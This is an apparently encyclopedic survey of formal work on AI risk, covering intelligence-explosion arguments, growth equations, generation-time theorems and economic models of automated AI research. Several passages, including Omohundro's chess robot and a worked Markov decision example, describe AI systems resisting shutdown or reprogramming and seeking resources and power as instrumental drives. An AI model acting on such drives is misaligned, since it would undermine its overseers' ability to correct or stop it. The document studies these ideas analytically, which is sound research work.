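# Formal and mathematical work on AI risk and the intelligence explosion

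## The informal arguments and what it means to formalise them

Formal work on AI risk restates claims about advanced artificial intelligence as equations, theorems or numerical models. Most of these claims began in essays and talks before they were treated mathematically, and most of the formal work has addressed two of them. One is that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing surge in AI capability. The other is that a highly capable machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gain power. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, dates the move towards more rigorous reasoning to the 2000s, when researchers began to apply decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, to imagined AI systems. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*,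 found that almost nobody had treated the explosion argument formally, nearly fifty years after its best-known statement.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument one paragraph in a long paper that is mostly about how brains represent meaning. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

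1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. The machine surpasses people at designing machines, because design is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine was the best that people could design, so it can design something better than itself.
4. Its successor can do the same, and so can every later one.
5. The improvements are large enough, and come quickly enough, to add up to an explosion.

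Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the repetition in step 4 is only implicit in Good's text. Good's definition also complicates step 3, because it compares the machine with any single person, while whole research communities design computers. A machine that outperforms each engineer might not outperform the field that built it.

The word "unquestionably" in step 5 rests on an unstated assumption about returns, meaning how much further improvement a given improvement makes possible. Returns diminish when each extra unit of input yields less than the last. Suppose that ability could be measured in units, that a machine of ability 100 designs one of ability 110, and that each later gain is half the one before. The next machines reach 115 and 117.5, and the series never gets past 120. Steps 1 to 4 all hold, because every machine designs a better one, but there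 is no explosion. If each machine were instead 10% better than its predecessor, ability would grow more than tenfold in 25 generations. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of an essential input, such as computing power for experiments.

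Good had views about returns but barely defended them. He thought it "fairly probable" that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible at all, doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), describes a similar progression. Engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They educate it and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good already used the word "unquestionably" here, about an "explosive" development in science, which a note defines as far faster than any science has ever seen. He considered whether very large brains might run into insuperable problems of organisation, allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and judged it "odds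 on" that there was none. He guessed 1978 for the date. An associate editor of the book added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. So the objection from diminishing returns, or something close to it, was in print before the 1965 paper.

Modellers use three terms to state step 5 precisely. A growth rate is the change in a quantity over some period divided by the quantity's starting size, so a quantity that goes from 200 to 220 in a year has grown by 10%. Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate. At 10% a year, each doubling takes a little over seven years. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed.

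If making AI algorithms 1% more efficient speeds up the discovery of further improvements by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, doubling efficiency multiplies the pace of discovery by $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41. The growth rate, which is the pace of discovery divided by the level of efficiency, therefore falls by about 29%. With an elasticity above 1, the growth rate would rise instead, without any extra researchers or computers. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity of new ideas to the existing stock of ideas is well below 1. AI research might be different once AI systems do it themselves, because better algorithms would then also supply better researchers. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, concludes from the evidence that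 this loop could overcome diminishing returns.

### Goals, intelligence and power

Whether fast improvement is dangerous depends on what capable machines aim to do, and the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even harmless-looking goals are no protection. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, explains the argument most plainly, using a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess. Letting that happen is a very bad action by the robot's own goal, so a capable enough robot will try to prevent it, even without any fear of death. It will also resist being reprogrammed to do something else, since it would then play less chess, and it will seek energy, matter and computing time, since these help with nearly any task. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and said that they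 would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) remarked that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, while some members of his lecture audiences had stood up red in the face.

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares actions by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Omohundro's argument that AI systems would behave this way draws on a theorem from economics, according to which an agent can be exploited if it does not act as if it maximised some expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will use time and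 energy going round in circles and end up no better off. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would find such flaws in itself and remove them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave this kind of argument less weight. He discussed the closely related case of inconsistent probabilities, and observed that an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by being somewhat incoherent and may save itself effort. This matters because much of the later mathematics assumes an agent that maximises expected utility.

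Bostrom's own version, which he brought to a much wider public in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, separates two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Someone who believes that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them can therefore still accept the thesis, since a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever else full rationality requires. Bostrom also allowed for exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a very complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, so it doesn't give the probability that developers would build one with a harmful goal.

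The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources, and he gave exceptions for most of them. For example, an agent might rewrite its own goals to make a promise believable. One with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence, and one that faces equally strong rivals, or has no easy way to expand, may find that extra resources aren't worth acquiring. But even a modest goal such as making 32 paperclips could lead an agent to accumulate resources endlessly, because it could always use more of them to recheck the count, provided that it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

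The phrase "a wide range of final goals" is precise enough for an essay, but a theorem that most goals reward gaining power requires a set of possible goals, a way of weighting them (there may be infinitely many), and a definition of power. Mathematicians can make these choices in several ways and get different theorems.

Formal versions of these arguments usually use a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward on average. Most versions also have a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that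 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

Omohundro's robot fits into three states: worn, repaired and off. The robot starts out worn. It can play a game, which earns 1 point but carries a 10% chance of a breakdown that leaves it off for good, or it can spend one step in the repair shop and earn nothing. Once repaired, it plays every step for 1 point and never breaks down. In the off state it earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value $V$ of always playing while worn satisfies

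$$V = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times V,$$

which gives about 5.3 points. Going for repair first is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ points, since a repaired robot's future games are worth 10. The optimal policy looks after the robot, although the reward depends on chess alone. Lower the discount factor to 0.5, however, and playing on is worth about 1.8 points against 1 for repair. The switch comes at a discount factor of about 0.76. "This robot will protect itself" is thus provable for a patient agent and false for an impatient one in exactly the same world.

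### Four kinds of formal work

A theorem is a statement that follows by logic from listed assumptions. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves, for instance, that under certain conditions an agent will extract useful resources even from a part of the world whose condition makes no difference to its utility. Anyone who wants to reject this conclusion has to say which assumption is wrong. But the proof assumes that the agent stands outside the world it acts on and always finds the best possible strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that the second assumption more or less amounts to omniscience, and they claim to have vindicated Omohundro and Bostrom "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". Whether a trained neural network behaves enough like the agent in the theorem is an empirical question, and the evidence has to come from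 studying networks.

A dynamic model uses equations to describe how quantities change over time. Researchers can use one to work out what follows from an assumed link between AI capability and the pace of AI research, and which part of that link matters most. Some of these models produce a finite-time singularity, a prediction that capability grows without limit before a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. He treats such an equation as a description that may fit well over a limited range, as exponential growth describes an animal population until overcrowding sets in. Researchers cannot establish from the model alone that the assumed link is right, or where the range ends.

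Calibration means setting a model's parameters from data so that it gives numerical answers. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress has reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stayed fixed. In their model, this requires each one-unit rise on an index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate the gain at about 9% since the launch of coding agents. The condition therefore does not seem to hold yet, though they think the figure has been rising. They stress that both the data and the model are vastly uncertain. Calibration can show which side of a threshold the present evidence falls on, but better data cannot correct an error in the equation behind the threshold.

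A probability calculation breaks an outcome such as human extinction into steps, assigns each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities. The inputs are usually somebody's judgement, and small changes in them compound, so five steps at 80% each give 33%, while five at 90% give 59%. Anyone who accepts all the inputs still has to accept the product, and two people with very different answers can find the step on which they disagree. The product covers only the route that the steps describe, so it underestimates the probability of the outcome if there are other routes.

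### Forms of publication

Where a piece of formal work was published partly determines how much outside checking it has had. A journal editor sends a submitted article to anonymous experts, who can demand changes or advise rejection. Bostrom thanks three such referees in his paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*. In computer science, a reviewed conference paper is often valued as highly as a journal article. A committee of researchers accepts or rejects submissions by a fixed date, with less time for revision than a journal allows. Large conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme where reviewing tends to be lighter and authors often bring unfinished ideas. Benson-Tilsen and Soares published in the proceedings of a workshop on AI, ethics and society.

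The remaining forms require no referees. Economists circulate working papers, sometimes for years, before a journal accepts them. A preprint is a full paper on a public server, where moderators screen it but don't referee it. The 2026 papers by Ord and by Cunningham and colleagues are preprints. A research organisation publishes an institute report under its own name and decides what review to arrange. Yudkowsky's 2013 text is an institute report. Authors publish forum posts when they choose, on sites such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and readers criticise them afterwards in public comments. These categories overlap. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, on the website of the institute Forethought, is Ord's preprint, and Virginia Tech reissued Good's 1965 paper as a technical report forty years later.

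Peer review is also more useful for some kinds of formal work than for others. A referee can check a proof line by line or confirm that a calibration handles its data properly, but knows no better than other experts whether future AI systems will satisfy the assumptions.

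## When self-improvement would run away: the argument and its equations

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as a list of premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

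1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

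### The premises

Chalmers gave two arguments for premise 1. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. A critic can answer that some processes in the brain are not mechanical, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers found these answers unconvincing, though he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 only "somewhere over one-half".

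Premise 2 depends on how developers create AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't get geniuses just by refining the process. Brain simulation has a similar drawback, because a more faithful simulation only copies the brain more closely. Developers can usually make a learning system more intelligent, however, by improving its learning algorithm or extending its training. Chalmers called methods that can be improved in this way extendible. He argued that developers would either use one from the start or soon find one with the first AI's help.

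Premise 3 is Good's part of the argument. It rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His formal version starts from any measurable ability $G$, such as skill at programming. Suppose that people can build a machine that exceeds them in $G$ by some factor $m$ greater than 1, and that whenever $G$ rises by some factor, the highest level of $G$ that a system can build into its successor rises by at least the same factor. Then the first machine can build one that is $m$ times better again, and after $n$ generations

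$$G_n \ge m^n G_0.$$

If $m$ is 1.1, $G$ passes a hundred times the human level in the 49th generation, even if the thesis holds for only those 49 generations.

Since $G$ can be any ability, the argument doesn't require a single thing called intelligence. It does need a second premise, that large enough gains in $G$ bring gains in abilities people care about, such as doing science or waging war. An explosion in programming skill might not improve those abilities. Chalmers called this a correlation obstacle and thought its seriousness was an open question. He took diminishing returns most seriously among the ways proportionality could fail, but he considered lack of motivation or deliberate prevention the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen.

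Chalmers offered little direct evidence for proportionality. His main example was the computer pioneer Alan Turing, whose design ability he thought only slightly greater than an average person's. Chalmers argued that this slight advantage allowed Turing to design a computer, whereas an average person would design "nothing of importance".

### Faster minds and more intelligent minds

The inequality for $G_n$ gives a number of generations but no dates. Those come from a separate argument about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Ord retells it as follows. Computing speed has been doubling every two years or so, a version of Moore's law. Suppose that AI systems take over the research that keeps the doublings coming, and that they run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year,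 the third half a year, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 4.$$

The third doubling ends after 3.5 years and the tenth after about 3.996. Computing speed passes any given finite level before the end of the fourth year.

None of these researchers has to be more intelligent than the first. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) therefore used "speed explosion" for a rapid increase in computing resources and reserved "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He also asked who would notice either one. If everything in a society of simulated minds sped up uniformly, the inhabitants would have nothing slower to compare themselves with. Outsiders could at first record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually they might not recognise what they were watching as intelligent, because fully compressed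 information looks like random noise to anyone without the key.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a blunter form of the distinction among Walsh's 2016 objections: a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. This is a good reason not to infer superintelligence from Solomonoff's sum, but it doesn't refute the sum itself. A few thousand researchers of ordinary human ability who did a century of work in a year would change the world a great deal. Chalmers similarly wrote that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an explosion.

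### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Chalmers's article drew 26 commentaries, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Many critics have questioned whether general intelligence is a coherent notion, or whether machines will reach the human level soon. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, granted for the sake of argument that it is and that they will, and disputed the assumptions about growth instead. Proponents usually have in mind machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so growth would have to stay fast across that whole range. World population shows how such projections can fail. It grew exponentially or faster for part of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

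Thorstad gave five reasons for doubt. The first was that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so its proponents need extraordinary evidence. The second was that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. Drug companies, for example, got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad attributed this decline to the research problems rather than the researchers, so he argued that AI researchers would face it too.

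The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes arbitrarily fast but the rest stays at the same speed, the whole process speeds up at most tenfold. The fourth is physical limits, since the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Finally, Thorstad argued that intelligence rises much more slowly than the quantities that engineers have increased. Transistor counts on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

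He also thought that the Turing example gave little support to Chalmers's argument. It is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It conflates intelligence with design ability, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still worse at designing computers. And it isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design others at all.

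The argument from performance is one of the weaker points because it depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players usually measure strength in Elo points. Ord notes that an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure, on which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise on the more basic measure, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

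The bottleneck argument is compatible with a great deal of acceleration. Ord uses the case of a tenfold speed-up to show how AI research could become dangerous without any explosion, since developers would get a decade's worth of human-only progress every year. The forum post *rebooting the singularity* announces a related paper, written with Tom Davidson of Forethought, which separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. The paper argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

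Thorstad argued that nobody has met the burden of proof for an intelligence explosion, but he did not claim to have shown that one is impossible. His point that ideas become harder to find is the most important of the five, and we can use an equation to calculate how much harder they would have to become to prevent an explosion.

### The disputed premise as an equation

Let $A$ be some measure of AI capability and $dA/dt$ the rate at which it improves. Economists often write the link between them as a power law:

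$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r.$$

The constant $k$ sets the overall pace of improvement. The exponent $r$ is the elasticity of that pace with respect to capability, so a 1% increase in capability raises the pace by about $r$%. With $k = 1$ and $A$ starting at 1, $A$ follows very different paths for four values of $r$.

| $r$ | Type of growth | $A$ at $t = 1$ | $A$ at $t = 1.9$ | $A$ at $t = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
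| 0 | linear | 2 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | exponential | 2.7 | 6.7 | 22,026 |
| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 4 | 400 | no value: infinite at $t = 2$ |

Below 1, capability keeps rising but its growth rate falls. At exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, as Chalmers's proportionality thesis implies if each generation improves on the last by the same factor and takes the same time. Above 1, the growth rate rises with capability, and the model has a finite-time singularity, meaning that capability becomes infinite at a finite time.

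The date of the singularity follows from a short calculation. The time that capability needs for a small step $dA$ is the size of the step divided by the speed, or $dA/A^{1.5}$ when $r$ is 1.5. Adding up all the steps from 1 to some level $A$ gives

$$t = \int_1^A \frac{da}{a^{1.5}} = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{A}}\right).$$

As $A$ grows without limit, $1/\sqrt{A}$ shrinks to zero and $t$ approaches 2. Capability reaches 100 at $t = 1.8$ and 10,000 at $t = 1.98$. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

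Solomonoff's example corresponds to $r = 2$, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. One factor of $A$ appears because engineers were already improving chips by a constant percentage per year of work, and the other because faster AI researchers do more years of work in each calendar year. His sum comes to four years because the researchers speed up only when a doubling is complete. If they sped up continuously, his other assumptions would give a singularity after about 2.9 years.

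Bostrom's 2014 book also has a model with an exponent of 2. In it, the rate of improvement is the design effort applied to the system, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, and difficulty falls in the same proportion. Bostrom inferred the falling difficulty from Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had kept the doublings going. Thorstad replies that, by one estimate, the effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so improvement was becoming harder.

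Yudkowsky's 2013 report on the intelligence explosion had discussed the same issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind becomes by working to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down the curve it believed these returns follow and compare it with history, from the evolution of the human brain to the progress of chess programs.

Growth with an exponent slightly above 1 is hard to tell apart from growth with one slightly below 1 for a long time. With $k = 1$ and $A$ starting at 1, the model reaches about 14,000 by $t = 10$ if $r$ is 0.99, and about 38,000 if $r$ is 1.01. Only the second case has a singularity, at $t = 100$. Over the first ten units of time, the size of $k$ matters far more than whether $r$ is slightly above or below 1.

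### When research gets harder

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that has the difficulty of finding ideas built into it, and several recent models of AI self-improvement start from it. In the form that Ord gives,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity. The parameter $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way, which economists call stepping on toes. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

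The parameter $\beta$, which is above 0, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, the effect that Thorstad's pond illustrates. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of technology lowers the growth rate by about 24%. A fixed workforce therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the real economy's exponential growth to a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers.

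AI systems could supply them much faster. Let $A$ now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it delivers per unit of computing power, and let $C$ be the computing power available. If AI does all the research, labour is compute times efficiency, $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

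With compute held fixed, this is the same power law with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$, so efficiency runs away if $\lambda > \beta$.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7, $\beta$ is 0.4, and efficiency doubles. The larger AI workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.62 and the harder problems multiply it by 0.76, so it rises by about 23%. If $\beta$ is 0.9 instead, the growth rate falls by about 13%. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's observation about drugs and crops gives a reason to expect a lower $r$ but doesn't show that $r$ is below 1.

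Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec made the same substitution decades earlier, for AI researchers who speed up hardware progress. This substitution is the most questionable step in the derivation, since it assumes that doubling effective computing power is as good as doubling the number of researchers.

A commenter on *rebooting the singularity* objected that AI researchers would be identical clones, and that a company staffed by copies of one engineer would share all her blind spots. The author replied that copies could learn different things and have different ideas. By contrast, a company that keeps hiring more human engineers has to accept weaker and weaker ones. If labour grows only as the square root of $CA$, the exponent becomes $1 + \lambda/2 - \beta$. With $\lambda$ at 0.7 and $\beta$ at 0.4, the exponent is 0.95, which is below 1, so the singularity disappears.

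### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the power law there is nothing between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord shows that this gap comes from the choice of equation. If the pace of improvement is any positive function $f(A)$, the time needed to reach infinity is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)},$$

where $A_0$ is the starting level. There is a singularity only if this integral is finite. For $f(A) = A \log A$ it is infinite, although the growth rate, $\log A$, keeps on rising. The solution is

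$$A(t) = A_0^{e^t}.$$

If capability starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 at $t = 1$, 168 at $t = 2$ and 1.1 million at $t = 3$. It eventually grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every time $t$.

Growth like this could arise if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same form for a similar reason and found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But small changes to the equation eliminate this kind of growth. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings back the singularity, and if ideas become slightly harder to find, growth may no longer be faster than exponential. Ord says he would consider the case little more than an interesting footnote if improvement really were continuous.

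### The time each cycle takes

Improvement comes in discrete cycles that each take time, because someone, or some AI system, has to design a change, train or build the successor and put it to work. Under the continuous equation $dA/dt = A^2$, capability starting from 1 reaches infinity at $t = 1$. If each cycle instead takes one unit of time, and the whole gain of $A^2$ arrives at the end, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five cycles, 3,263,442. That is extremely fast, but a finite number of cycles with finite gains can't add up to infinity.

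A singularity therefore requires the cycles to become shorter. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time, and proves a theorem about it. Let $T_n$ be the generation time of the $n$th cycle and $\Delta A_n$ the capability gained in it. There is a singularity if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

If the generation times add up to a finite total, infinitely many cycles finish within a finite time. If the gains also add up to infinity, capability has passed every finite level by then. Both conditions are necessary, because only finitely many cycles fit before any given date if the total time is infinite, and capability has a ceiling if the total gain is finite.

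Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose that the $n$th cycle takes $1/n$ of a year. The cycles keep getting shorter, but their total length in years, $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, grows without bound, so there is no singularity, however large the gains. If the $n$th cycle takes $1/n^2$ of a year, the total is only about 1.64 years, and there is a singularity even if each cycle adds just one unit of capability. Moravec had found the same contrast for computer hardware, where a quadratic speed-up over the generations is enough for a singularity and a linear one isn't. His equations and Kurzweil's belong to a little-known literature by computer scientists, which Anders Sandberg surveyed in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (2013).

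Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Any minimum, however short, rules out a singularity. Once generation times reach the minimum, capability grows linearly if each generation adds a fixed amount, and exponentially if each adds a fixed percentage.

How much this matters in practice depends on how long the minimum is. In an example from Chalmers, each machine spends two years of subjective time building a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. With no minimum, speed and intelligence both become infinite after four years. The 49th successor is the first with a hundred times the original intelligence, and to keep to the schedule its predecessor would have to design and build it in less than a quarter of a microsecond. The 49th successor arrives after about 4.8 years if every cycle takes at least a week, and after 50 years if every cycle takes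 at least a year. Neither case has a singularity, but the first would look much like one to the people living through it.

Real generation times vary widely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process might take decades, while improving the main training run of an AI model takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model and directs its work can take seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Testing also takes time, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues from computability theory that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

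Ord considers it plausible that human researchers would first produce ordinary exponential progress. As AI took over the work, cycles would shorten and the growth rate would climb, so progress would be faster than exponential for a time. Once cycles could get no shorter, growth would settle into a new, much steeper exponential, until capability approached some ceiling and leveled off.

Burtsev (2026), in the preprint *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit using a different method. He calculates a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for a disease. This number is the boost that a small gain in AI capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

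If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small gain can't double faster than about once every ten months, however many researchers and chips a developer adds. If a cycle takes one month, the effect can double in a little under two months at the fastest. In Burtsev's model, the number can drop back below 1 as research gets harder, which ends the amplification. Capability can still rise quickly while the number is below 1 if people and computers contribute enough from outside.

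So a measured acceleration is weak evidence of a coming singularity. If monthly growth in capability went from 10% to 20% and then 30%, someone using the power law would infer an exponent above 1, but the same figures fit a curve that stays finite at every date. Thorstad objected to the Turing example because one stretch of a curve doesn't determine the rest. This objection applies equally to sceptics who point to a recent slowdown. Ord suggests that regulators ask the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

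### What the quantity measures

$A$ has stood for several different things in these equations, and the results depend on which one is meant. Chalmers noted that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic scale, where steady 10% gains become equal additions. Ord finds that the singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. Changing the scale in this way can therefore affect whether growth is faster than exponential, but not whether there is a singularity.

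The exception is a scale with an upper end. Suppose an AI system makes fewer and fewer mistakes, until at some date it makes none. The average time between its mistakes is then infinite, but its accuracy is only 100%. Ord applies this to a widely used measure from the research organisation METR, the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in METR's tests. The system might still be poor at learning from few examples, or at anything else the tests don't measure.

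The derivation from Jones's equation has a similar limitation. In that equation $A$ is efficiency, so a singularity in $A$ means unlimited AI labour of the kind that already exists. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion, and says there is still no actual model of an intelligence explosion. He regards the efficiency version as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that brought larger gains.

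But unlimited labour may not produce every kind of intelligence. Much recent progress has come from training AI systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. On problems without such a check, running more copies of a system may not help if none of them can tell good work from bad.

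## Economic models of automated AI research and what the data say

The equations in the previous section treat AI research as a single kind of labour. Economists who study automation usually divide work into many tasks and assume that machines take these over a few at a time. Growth then depends heavily on the tasks that people still do. This approach fits the present situation better, since AI now does part of the research and people do the rest.

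### From automating the economy to automating AI research

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied a task model to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treated tasks as complements, meaning that plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. When an economy automates steelmaking, steel gets cheaper and takes up a smaller share of spending, and further growth depends increasingly on whatever is still expensive, such as nursing. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, could explain why two centuries of automation haven't made growth explode. Aghion and his co-authors then let AI automate research tasks too. If some of these tasks still need people, they can hold growth back. If machines do all of them, growth can become explosive, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

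In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of such an explosion in economic statistics. He tested whether computing can substitute for other products and inputs. If it can, people should spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, owners of capital should receive a growing share of national income, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. But an acceleration inside a few AI companies would show up in national statistics only after it had changed the wider economy, so these tests can't give much warning.

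Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, focused on AI research itself. He measured progress by effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. In his simulations, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, including the design of chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. His median estimate was about three years from AI that can do 20% of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it.

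In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Their main reason for thinking it could was that investment can expand an AI workforce but not a human one. More AI workers produce more output, which pays for more AI workers. They weighed nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, but they thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

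Daniel Eth and Davidson considered only software progress in their 2025 report for Forethought, leaving out chips and the wider economy. They assumed that AI systems do all the research on AI software while computing power stays fixed, and asked how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, each doubling takes less time than the last. This number of doublings is the return on research effort. In Jones's equation it equals $\lambda/\beta$, so the condition is the same as before, $\lambda > \beta$. Researchers can estimate the return from past progress, which makes this form of the condition useful, but the model assumes full automation, which doesn't yet hold.

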